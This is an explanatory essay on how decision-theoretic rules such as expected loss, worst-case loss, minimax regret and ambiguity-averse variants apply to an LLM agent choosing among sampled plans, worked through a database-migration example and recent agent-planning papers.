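# Choosing among an AI agent's sampled plans: worst-case loss, regret, info-gap robustness or expected value

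## How an agent's choice among sampled plans becomes a decision problem

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. The model generates its text partly at random, so an agent that plans the same task twice often produces different plans. Developers use this variation by having the agent draft several plans and adding a step that selects one to carry out.

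Decision theory offers several rules for choosing when results depend on circumstances the chooser does not control, and these rules can lead to different choices from the same list of plans. Minimising expected loss means choosing the plan with the lowest average loss, weighting each circumstance by its probability. The worst-case rule (also known as maximin) selects the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done in the same circumstances, and minimax regret selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With info-gap robustness, the chooser first sets an acceptable result, then ranks plans by how wrong the chooser's estimates can be before each plan misses it.

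Most current agent systems pick the candidate plan with the highest score. Whether this resembles one of the four rules, and which one, depends on what the score measures and when the agent computes it.

### Choosing among finished runs

The usual procedure is Best-of-N, which *FUSE* (2026) defines as sampling N responses to a query independently and using a verifier's scores to select the one to return. The verifier is typically another language model or a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an output is. Voting is an alternative. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) had agents choose one of several runs by majority vote or by a judge model's verdict. They found that agents often had a correct run among them but failed to pick it.

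*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful selector. Its verifier model reads two runs side by side and rates each on a 20-step scale. The method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, rather than keeping only the most probable one. It then compares the candidates in a small tournament and submits the one with the best record. Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work, with five runs of GPT-5.5 per task. A single run succeeded on 83.1% of tasks and the selected run on 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so selection recovered somewhat more than a third of the possible gain.

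All of these runs had already finished, so any surprises in the task had already occurred, and the verifier only had to identify which run had worked. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes experiments with both this kind of selection and a different kind. In "trajectory-level" Best-of-3, the agent does the whole task three times and a verifier picks a result. In "step-level" Best-of-3, the agent drafts three possible next actions from the same history and executes only the one the verifier picks.

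Picking among finished runs is possible only when the agent can repeat the task and discard the results. A coding agent in a sandbox can do this, but an agent that must move a company's live database cannot, because there is only one database and the first attempt changes it. In that case, the choice has to be made before any plan is run, so the verifier has to predict each plan's outcome.

### Choosing before acting

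An agent can predict the result of an action by having a language model simulate it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a textual description of the next state, such as a webpage, a terminal's output or a user's reply. In the planner from *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a language model proposes K actions, the world model predicts one next state for each, and the language model reads all K action-state pairs and selects an action. Each step takes K + 2 model calls, so considering five candidates takes seven calls instead of the one needed to act directly. *Seer* (2026) applies the same idea to research agents, using a simulator that predicts what a tool would return so that the agent can compare candidate calls before making any.

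*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses tasks in which a single mistake can be fatal. Its running example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. The system, also called TAPE, first has the language model draft several plans, each a sequence of actions with a predicted state after every action. It then merges matching states, which turns the plans into a graph. A path through the graph can join the start of one plan to the end of another, so the agent has more options than the model drafted. The model assigns an expected reward to each state and an expected cost to each action. In Sokoban, the reward is 1 for a solved puzzle, −1 for a position from which no solution remains, and 0 otherwise. A solver (a conventional optimisation program) then finds the path with the highest total reward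 that stays within the budget.

TAPE then restricts the language model to outputting the next action on that path. After each action, TAPE compares the real state with the predicted one and replans if they differ. If the solver reports that no path fits the budget, the agent can fall back on another policy or replan with looser limits.

On the easier Sokoban puzzles, with GPT-4.1 mini (a small model from 2025), TAPE succeeded 46% of the time. Best-of-4 versions of two standard agent designs, which sampled the same number of plans per step, succeeded 22% and 8% of the time, so extra sampling does not explain the gain. The solver seems to explain only a little of it, since letting the language model choose the path instead lowered success to 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Drafting more plans helped up to four, but eight did worse, perhaps because the language model made more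 mistakes in assembling the larger graph.

The other system comes from Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*. After each episode their agent writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole in a grid, and keeps those that would have improved its predictions. When it has to act, it proposes up to four actions, simulates the result of each, and repeats this from the simulated states to a depth of about three steps. Each action receives the score

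Q = r′ − λ + γV̂(o′)

where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, λ a small penalty for taking a step, γ a discount on later rewards, and V̂(o′) the estimated value of the predicted next state o′. The agent takes the action with the highest Q.

Holt and colleagues tested the planner on a text version of FrozenLake, a game in which stepping into a hole ends the episode. The planner earned a total return of 31.8, compared with −265.2 for an agent that reasons and acts without facts or lookahead. An agent with the facts but no lookahead earned 20.2, and its error bars overlap widely with the planner's. Most of the improvement came from knowing where the holes are, and searching ahead added less. In other tests, lookahead without the facts sometimes made the agent perform worse.

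Neither system evaluates how a plan would fare if the forecast were wrong. Holt and colleagues run their simulator at temperature zero, where the model returns its most probable text, so each action has exactly one predicted result. TAPE's graph can contain two results for one action if two drafts predicted different ones, but the solver maximises over both and may build its path on the better result, as though the agent could choose how the world responds. Replanning fixes some of these problems, but it cannot help when the agent cannot undo the action that reveals the forecast was wrong.

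### Plans, futures and scores

An agent that "samples several times" may be sampling plans, possible futures of one plan, or scores of one plan. Sampling plans gives it more to choose from. Sampling futures shows how a plan's result varies with circumstances. Sampling scores shows how much the score varies when the same plan is scored repeatedly. Papers use the same few letters for all three, so they are easy to confuse.

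In *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated household robot drafts N candidate actions. A verifier judges each one M times, yes or no, and the robot executes the action with the highest average. The M verdicts are scores. *SWE-World* (2026) takes N attempts at fixing a software bug and has a model simulate a test report M times for each attempt. Each fix already exists and either works or doesn't, so its M reports are repeated guesses at one fixed fact. They are easier to mistake for M possible futures than the verdicts are.

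Scoring each plan several times is useful because candidates' scores are often close. When *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues to 36 tasks on which some runs had succeeded and others failed, the median gap in score was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. Averaging K scores divides the variance of the random error by K. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, increasing the number of scores from one to sixteen raised the share of pairs that the verifier ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging does not reduce bias, as they point out. For example, if every score for a database migration is based on the assumption that the backup is sound, averaging a thousand scores will not remove that assumption.

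Uncertainty about the scorer is therefore separate from uncertainty about the world. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between the randomness of a language model's output and the randomness of its environment. The paper argues that most planning methods for language models deal with the model's randomness, by sampling more reasoning, and overlook the environment's. One of its tests is a choice between two stocks. The safe stock always yields a profit of 0.9, and the risky stock yields 1 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise, or 0.6 on average. The safe stock is better on average, but a planner that simulates one future for each stock will see the risky one come out ahead 60% of the time, and a planner that goes by each stock's most frequent outcome will always prefer the risky one.

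PlanU avoids the mistake by keeping a whole distribution of returns for each action. By default, it still compares actions by the mean of that distribution, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, so it is an expected-value planner with better information.

Some of the uncertainty about the world comes from other people. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested lookahead in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players' orders take effect together. The agent sampled several candidate orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the order whose predicted board looked best. This helped mainly when the language model was also given the other players' orders, which the agent wouldn't know in a real game.

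An agent can also write its uncertainties down. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model's reasoning about a household task is full of unstated assumptions, for instance that the food is in the living room. Their system turns these into a tree of true-or-false branches. Each path through the tree describes one possible state of affairs and ends in an action, which may be a message to a collaborator. A path's score is the likelihood of its state of affairs times the progress the action would make in it, minus a weighted cost. This comes close to a textbook decision problem, except that the score counts an action's progress only in the state of affairs its own path describes. An action that does tolerably well in every case therefore scores no higher for it. To account for this, the agent has to evaluate every plan in every case.

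### The loss table

A *plan* is a course of action that the agent has generated and could carry out. The *menu* is the set of plans it chooses from. A *scenario* is a possible state of the world that the agent does not control and that affects how a plan turns out. The *loss* of a plan in a scenario is how bad the result would be, in some fixed unit, and a *loss table* gives the loss of each plan in each scenario. Some authors maximise gains or utilities instead, which is equivalent to minimising losses with the sign reversed.

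Suppose an agent must migrate a production database, moving the data behind a live service to a new system. Losses are measured in hours of work, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Plan | S1: all as documented (probability 0.90) | S2: hidden dependency (0.08) | S3: corrupt backup (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: migrate in place | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| B: make a staged copy | 8 | 12 | 50 |
| C: stop, ask and wait | 40 | 40 | 40 |

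Plan A changes the live database directly. It is quick if the documentation is right, but causes a very large loss if something goes wrong and the backup is useless. Plan B copies the data and switches over in stages, which takes longer when all goes well but limits the damage if something goes wrong. In Plan C, the agent stops, asks the user and waits, which loses 40 hours whatever the state of the database. This is a *fallback plan*, one with a known and nearly constant loss. A sensible engineer would want to test the backup first, but the example leaves out that fourth plan to keep the table small.

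The *probability* of a scenario is the agent's estimate of how likely it is, and the three probabilities add up to 1. The *regret* of a plan in a scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best plan on the menu in that scenario. If everything is as documented, plan B has a regret of 6 hours, because it takes 8 hours and the best plan, A, takes 2.

The columns represent uncertainty about the world, but the entries are also uncertain because the scorer may be wrong. For example, the true loss from plan A with a corrupt backup might be 60 hours or 300. Such an error affects some decision rules more than others.

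A lookahead planner that simulates only the most likely future uses only the S1 column, so it selects plan A. Minimising expected loss also selects plan A here. But if plan A lost 1,000 hours in S3, plan B would have the lowest expected loss, and the single-future planner would still select A because it doesn't simulate S3.

With only one column, the plan with the smallest loss also has the smallest average loss, worst case and regret, so these rules all choose it. With several columns, one plan may *dominate* another, meaning that it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. If the agent had also drafted a hastier staged copy, with losses of 9, 15 and 60, Plan B would beat it in every column, and the agent could discard it without using probabilities. If a single plan is at least as good as all the others in every scenario, the agent can take that plan without choosing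 a rule.

In the migration table, plan A is best if everything is as documented, plan B if there is a hidden dependency, and plan C if the backup is corrupt, so the choice depends on the decision rule. Expected loss selects plan A, the worst-case rule selects plan C, and minimax regret selects plan B. Info-gap robustness can select any of the three, depending on the *requirement*, which is the largest loss that the user will accept. For example, it may select different plans for a user who needs the migration finished today and a user who can spare a working week.

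## The case for expected loss

As a formula, the expected loss of a plan is:

EL(plan) = Σ P(s) × L(plan, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of scenario s, L(plan, s) is the plan's loss in that scenario, and the sum runs over all scenarios. Philosophers and economists usually call this rule "maximising expected utility", where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is.

For the database migration, the calculation is:

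- Plan A: 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.4 hours
- Plan B: 0.90 × 8 + 0.08 × 12 + 0.02 × 50 = 9.16 hours
- Plan C: 40 hours in every scenario, so 40 hours

Plan A has the lowest expected loss, at 5.4 hours. The corrupt backup has a probability of only 2%, but it contributes 2 of those hours, more than a third.

The same arithmetic gives the value of information. Suppose the agent could test the backup before choosing. If the backup turned out to be corrupt, the agent would switch to plan C and lose 40 hours instead of 100. Otherwise it would go ahead with plan A. Its expected loss would fall from 5.4 to 4.2 hours, so the test is worth up to 1.2 hours of work. Under the worst-case rule, even a one-minute test isn't worth running, because the worst loss is 40 hours without the test and 40 hours plus a minute with it.

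DeLLMa, a 2024 method, was an early attempt to have language models choose this way. It prompted a model to list the unknown factors in a decision, estimate their probabilities and compare outcomes, and then it selected the action with the highest expected utility. The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) uses stated probabilities to calculate the value of asking the user a question. It asks only multiple-choice or yes-no questions, so it can list every possible answer. It predicts how likely each answer is and has the language model re-estimate the probabilities given each one. These new estimates may not average out to the original probabilities, as they would under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. The calculated value of a question can therefore be wrong even when each estimate looks sensible.

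### What the axioms require

Nothing in the formula explains why a chooser should care about averages. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains in detail:

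- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, it stays so when the chooser mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

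They proved that a chooser's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which the chooser always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore also accepts ranking options by their average utility, weighted by probability.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended this in 1954 to choices where the probabilities aren't given. Each of his options has a result for every state of the world, like a row of a loss table. The most debated of his six axioms is the *sure-thing principle*, under which someone comparing two plans ignores any scenario where both have the same result. If a corrupt backup meant 60 hours were lost under both plan A and plan B, the choice between them should depend only on the other two scenarios and stay the same if the 60 became 600. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all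 six axioms chooses as if minimising expected loss with one particular set of probabilities. The principle is reasonable only if the choice of plan doesn't affect which scenario occurs. The state of the backup meets this condition because it is fixed before the agent starts, but a scenario such as "the migration fails" would not.

Defenders of the axioms argue that anyone who violates them can end up worse off by their own standards. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after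 three swaps he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

An academic who foresaw the third swap would refuse the second. Gustafsson accepts this but replies with a different series of offers in which foresight doesn't help. In that series, the academic foresees that refusing the first offer would leave him with the associate post, so he pays immediately to keep the professorship he already had.

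This example concerns circular preferences, which the worst-case rule never produces because it ranks every plan by a single number. The disagreement is over the Independence and Continuity axioms.

The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard challenge to Independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, there are 100 tickets, and the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 of those 34, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options, so Independence requires the same choice both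 times.

Suppose someone with these preferences faces the second choice, but first learns whether her ticket is one of the 66 that pay nothing. Beforehand, she plans to go for the $2,500. If she then learns that she is still in the game, she will take a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 1-in-34 chance of nothing, because she likes certainty. If she can foresee this, she will pay a small fee to fix her choice in advance, even though she could have had the same gamble for free. According to Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the usual defence of Independence is that anyone who violates it would be forced to act against their own preference in some sequence of choices like this.

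Some critics reply that the decision-maker should stick to her plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this makes sense, since it seems to require her to choose something she doesn't prefer at that moment. I find the reply more convincing for software than for people, because developers can write code that holds an agent to its plan.

The worst-case rule conflicts most plainly with Continuity. If a plan has any chance of losing 100 hours, the rule ranks a certain loss of 40 hours above it, even when that chance is one in a billion and the plan otherwise loses 2 hours. Many people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Continuity is also the axiom that exploitation arguments support least. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the other three axioms with full money pumps, but its argument for Continuity falls just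 short of being one.

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still pick the wrong plan if, for example, it puts the probability of a corrupt backup at 2% when the true frequency is 20%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that theorems like Savage's are a way to interpret choices, not to prescribe them. In Savage's theory, the probabilities are whatever numbers fit a pattern of choices, and they need not match anything in the world.

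### Averages over many decisions

The argument from repetition does connect minimizing expected loss to actual results. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 migrations like the one in the table, on unrelated databases. If it always uses plan A, it will lose about 5,400 hours in total, give or take 900. With plan B it would lose about 9,160 hours, and with plan C exactly 40,000. Around 20 of the plan A migrations will go very badly, but plan A's total is almost certain to be the lowest of the three. This is because, by the law of large numbers, the average loss over many independent trials is very likely to be close to the expected loss.

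The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out several objections to the long-run argument. People make many important decisions only once or a few times, and even over a long run, the law of large numbers makes an average loss close to the expected loss highly probable, not certain. The argument also assumes that the trials are independent, which is a particular problem for AI agents. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a company's backup software has been writing unreadable files. Then the 1,000 backups are either all sound or all corrupt, and using plan A throughout carries a 2% chance of losing 100,000 hours. The expected loss per migration is still 5.4 hours, but repetition no longer evens out the results. Copies of one model working for many customers can likewise share a mistaken assumption.

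Repetition gives no support for minimising expected loss when a single loss can end the run. For example, suppose a gambler can stake any part of her money on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each time maximises her expected wealth. After ten rounds, that expected wealth is about six times what she started with, but only because of the 0.6% chance that she wins every round and has any money left. Similarly, if a corrupt backup under plan A led the company to shut the agent down for good, the agent would have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 migrations.

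A defender of expected loss can answer that the table should give shutdown a loss greater than 100 hours, because shutdown also prevents all the work the agent would have done later. That change may well give the right choice, but the justification then comes from the axioms, because there is no long run over which the losses could average out.

### Putting severity in the loss

The same answer applies to the complaint that expected loss ignores disasters. If losing the database is worse than 100 hours of work, then 100 is the wrong entry. If x is plan A's loss in hours when the backup is corrupt, plan A's expected loss is 3.4 + 0.02x, which exceeds plan B's 9.16 when x is more than 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. The true figure could easily be higher if the company would permanently lose its customers' records, and the rule would then select plan B.

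The idea that the same loss can be worse for one person than another goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. He considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not, because 9,000 ducats matters far more to the pauper.

The agent can measure severity using von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. It can ask the user what chance of losing the records would be just as bad as a certain 40-hour wait, if the migration would otherwise take 2 hours. If the answer is 1%, then 40 = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01x, and losing the records counts as 3,802 hours. With that value, plan A's expected loss rises to about 79 hours, which makes it the worst of the plans.

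This method fails if the user says that no chance of disaster is acceptable. Assigning disaster an infinite loss would represent that answer, but every plan with any chance of disaster would then have the same infinite expected loss, whether the chance was one in a billion or one in two. Some philosophers instead rank avoiding catastrophe strictly ahead of everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this makes choices hypersensitive to trivial differences in value.

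The choice depends on the probabilities as well as the losses. If the agent moves probability from S1 to S3 and leaves S2 at 8%, plan B becomes better than plan A once the probability of S3 exceeds about 8.7%, and plan C becomes the best once it exceeds about 75%. Plan A still has the lowest expected loss even if a corrupt backup is four times as likely as the agent thinks. Errors in the estimated losses matter too, because the plan with the lowest estimated loss is often one whose losses the agent has underestimated.

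### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to expected loss is that the agent may have no good basis for any particular probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment that shows how people choose in that situation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People first choose between winning a prize if the drawn ball is red and winning it if the ball is black, and most choose red. They then choose between winning if the ball is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow, and most choose black or yellow.

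No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second, where yellow wins on either bet, implies the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because they differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each choice it pays the same on both bets. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 in the first choice and 60 in 90 in the second.

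Many theorists regard these choices as reasonable, and some represent the chooser's beliefs by a whole set of probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that treating the choices as rational also means accepting behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. Suppose someone has bet that the ball drawn from the urn is black or yellow, and a friend offers to tell her whether it is yellow and let her change her bet. If it isn't yellow, she is back to choosing between red and black, and she may well switch to red, as she did in the first choice. Her plan would then amount to betting on red or yellow, which she had rejected. If she foresees this, she has a reason to pay her friend not to tell her.

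Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that turning down free information reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. The news would lead the woman in the example to a bet that she now considers worse, so she isn't confused in refusing it. But for an agent that can run tests and ask questions, a rule that sometimes favors avoiding the answers has a practical drawback.

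### Wald's theorem and its limits

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem that supports expected loss without assuming that the chooser has any probabilities. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do for each set of data the chooser might observe. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it, and it is a *Bayes rule* if it minimises expected loss for some prior, an assignment of probabilities made before seeing the data. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the theorem as follows: under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. So someone who refuses to use probabilities but avoids dominated rules will still choose as if they had some, or nearly so.

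*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches a geometric argument that every admissible rule has the lowest expected loss for some set of probabilities over the scenarios. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the different scenarios. If the chooser can pick between rules at random, the space between the points fills in to form a region. An admissible rule must lie on the region's lower boundary, since otherwise some other rule would do better. A flat surface can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the tilt of the surface gives those probabilities.

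This works only if the region includes its boundary. It always does when there are finitely many plans and scenarios and random choice is allowed. When there are infinitely many, the theorem needs further conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes Wald's original conditions as quite strong, and explains that Bayes rules alone generally do not cover every admissible rule when the set of scenarios is not compact (roughly, when it is unbounded or lacks some of its limit points). Wald therefore also included limits of Bayes rules and other generalised Bayes rules. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) recounts how the statistician Lucien Le Cam later removed or weakened several of the conditions.

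Each of the three migration plans is the best one in some scenario, so each minimises expected loss, and is therefore a Bayes choice, if that scenario is probable enough. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one plan to another, but it does show what probabilities a cautious choice implies. With the probability of S2 at 8%, someone who selects plan C chooses as if the backup had more than a 75% chance of being corrupt. A defender of expected loss can ask whether anyone believes that, and a defender of the worst-case rule can answer that the choice is not meant to express a belief.

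In some problems, admissibility excludes nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies a policymaker deciding whether to adopt a treatment when even unlimited data would only narrow its effect to a range. If the data could determine the effect exactly, only rules of the form "treat if the evidence exceeds some threshold" would be admissible, because a threshold rule would dominate any other kind. The paper proves that when the data leave a range, every rule is admissible. Choosing a rule therefore requires a further criterion, such as worst-case loss or minimax regret.

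Minimising expected loss does not always avoid dominated plans either. An agent that gives a corrupt backup zero probability will be indifferent between plan A and an otherwise identical plan that loses 1,000 hours when the backup is corrupt. *Bayes with No Shame* shows that with finitely many scenarios, giving each one a positive probability prevents this, but that helps only with scenarios the agent has listed.

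The agent still needs a source for its probabilities, and a language model may state one probability and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether models' stated beliefs fit their actions. Its framework covers agents that choose better options more often, even if they don't always maximise expected utility. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks models for both a decision and a probability in medical diagnosis problems, then works out which losses would explain the decisions. It needs the probability because different combinations of beliefs and losses can lead to the same decision. An agent that chose plan B for the migration, for example, might think a corrupt backup is more likely than 2%, or it might count the damage under plan A as more than 288 hours.

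## The case for worst-case loss

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It selects the plan with the smallest value of:

W(plan) = max over s of L(plan, s)

In the database migration, plan A can lose up to 100 hours, plan B up to 50 and plan C up to 40, so the rule selects plan C and the agent stops to ask the user.

Compared with plan B, plan C saves 10 hours if the backup is corrupt, but adds 32 hours if everything is as documented and 28 if there is a hidden dependency. Abraham Wald, who brought the worst-case rule into statistics, wrote in 1950 that such a solution seems reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*). The case for the rule is also strong when an opponent picks the scenario, and when some outcomes are unacceptable while gains above a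 safe minimum matter little.

### When an opponent picks the scenario

The rule is exactly right in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. Suppose an attacker can corrupt the backup or plant a hidden dependency, knows which plan the agent will choose, and wants the company to lose as many hours as possible. Under plan A, the attacker will corrupt the backup and the company will lose 100 hours. Under plan B it will lose 50, and under plan C it will lose 40 whatever the attacker does. Each plan's actual loss is its worst loss, so the agent minimises the company's actual loss by choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, which is plan C.

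This remains true if the attacker has to move without seeing the agent's choice. The attacker can ensure that the company loses at least 40 hours by corrupting the backup, and the agent can limit the loss to 40 by choosing plan C, so neither can expect to do better against a competent opponent.

In some games the agent has to choose at random to get the best guarantee. Say the attacker can disable one of two servers, the agent must pick one to use, and the company loses 100 hours if they pick the same one. Either choice has a worst-case loss of 100 hours. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected loss to 50 hours, as long as the attacker can't predict the result.

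However, a disk doesn't fail in response to the agent's choice of plan. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, treats a robot's decision as a game against nature. If the robot has no idea what nature will do, it can assume that nature knows its action and picks the costliest response. If it has observed nature over many trials, it can estimate how often each response occurs and minimise the average cost. In his example with three actions, worst-case analysis always selects the first. Minimising the average cost selects the second action under one set of probabilities and the first under another, so sound statistics are worth having.

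When no adversary chooses the outcome, plan C still limits the loss to 40 hours, but the agent can now expect to do much better. If the probabilities in the table are right, plan A has a 90% chance of losing only 2 hours.

AI agents face both kinds of uncertainty. A backup file doesn't adapt to the agent, but someone who hides instructions in a webpage may have designed them around the way agents behave. Even then, the game is rarely zero-sum. A thief who wants a company's customer records gains nothing from wasting its engineers' time, and might prefer the migration to go smoothly. The worst case is still an upper limit on the loss, but such an opponent may cause far less.

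### Unacceptable outcomes

The best-known argument for the rule outside games comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people want an adequate share of goods such as rights, opportunities and income, and don't care how their share compares with others'. Rawls argued that it made sense for them to judge each option by its worst outcome, because they had no sound basis for probabilities, could secure a minimum they could live with, and might otherwise end up in a position they could not accept. The economist John Harsanyi objected that the rule gives up large benefits to avoid tiny risks.

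In 2006, Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before it has scientific proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he requires that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the worst-case rule guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added the condition that the outcomes be realistic.

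The migration table does not meet these conditions. It gives probabilities, though they may be poor. The user presumably cares about the difference between waiting 40 hours and finishing in 8. Plan B's worst loss is 50 hours, and a user who can accept 40 can probably accept 50. If a corrupt backup under either plan meant a hospital permanently lost its patient records, the case for plan C would be much stronger.

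Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, which fits his conditions if the premium is small and the uninsured loss would be ruinous. But maximizing expected utility also favors insurance if ruin is bad enough for the buyer, so the example does little to distinguish the two rules. Climate change is a better test because the probabilities of its worst outcomes are harder to establish. Gardiner thinks disagreements about climate precautions are mostly about whether his conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

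The requirement that outcomes be realistic can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the agent adds an unlikely scenario in which the user is away for a month and plan C loses 700 hours. If the other plans don't depend on the user, plan B now has the smallest worst loss and becomes the choice. Hopster notes that several philosophers have proposed similar limits, including Henry Shue, who calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement".

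Excluding an outcome as unrealistic looks like a rough judgement of probability, and the first condition assumes that nobody can make one. David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, argues that judging whether a threat is plausible is different from judging how probable it is. He judges plausibility by scientific considerations such as precedent, analogy and coherence with other knowledge. An agent could apply his test by including a scenario only if it can describe how it would happen. That would exclude baseless scenarios but keep many that are merely very unlikely, and the worst-case rule treats those the same as likely ones.

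Others doubt that any formula captures precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim to have matched people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends impossibility results against precautionary rules to cases without probabilities, where defenders had hoped the results would not apply.

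### The worst probability in a range

An agent often knows the probabilities only roughly. It might have evidence that the probability of a corrupt backup is between 2% and 20%, and no reason to prefer any figure in that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, for this situation. The agent calculates each plan's expected loss under every probability distribution it considers possible, then chooses the plan whose largest expected loss is smallest.

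Suppose the probability of a hidden dependency stays at 8%, so that any extra probability for S3 comes from S1. The worst distribution for plans A and B then gives S3 its full 20%:

- Plan A: 0.72 × 2 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.20 × 100 = 23.0 hours
- Plan B: 0.72 × 8 + 0.08 × 12 + 0.20 × 50 = 16.7 hours
- Plan C: 40 hours

The rule selects plan B. It is the same as minimising expected loss if the agent considers only one distribution possible, and the same as Wald's rule if the agent considers every distribution possible.

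Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain choices like those Ellsberg described. In their version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on the known urn. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calculates what the bets are worth to someone who values each bet at its worst probability. If the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 30% and 70%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $30, because the probability of red might be only 30%. The same bet on black is also worth $30, because the probability of red might be 70%. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50.

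Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms that keep completeness, transitivity and continuity but weaken Independence. The weaker version requires a preference between two options to survive mixing both with a third only when the third has the same result in every scenario. They add *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, because mixing can be a hedge. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. The full Independence axiom doesn't allow a chooser who values the two bets equally to prefer the coin toss to either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a chooser who satisfies their axioms acts as if judging each option by the worst distribution for it in some set.

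In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), Gilboa argues that rationality does not require a single prior. But the theorem doesn't specify which set of priors an agent should use, just as Savage's doesn't specify which probabilities to use. If the upper limit on S3's probability were 5% instead of 20%, the rule would select plan A. Instead of estimating how likely a corrupt backup is, the agent has to estimate how likely it could possibly be, which may be easier but still requires evidence.

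### Averaging the worst outcomes

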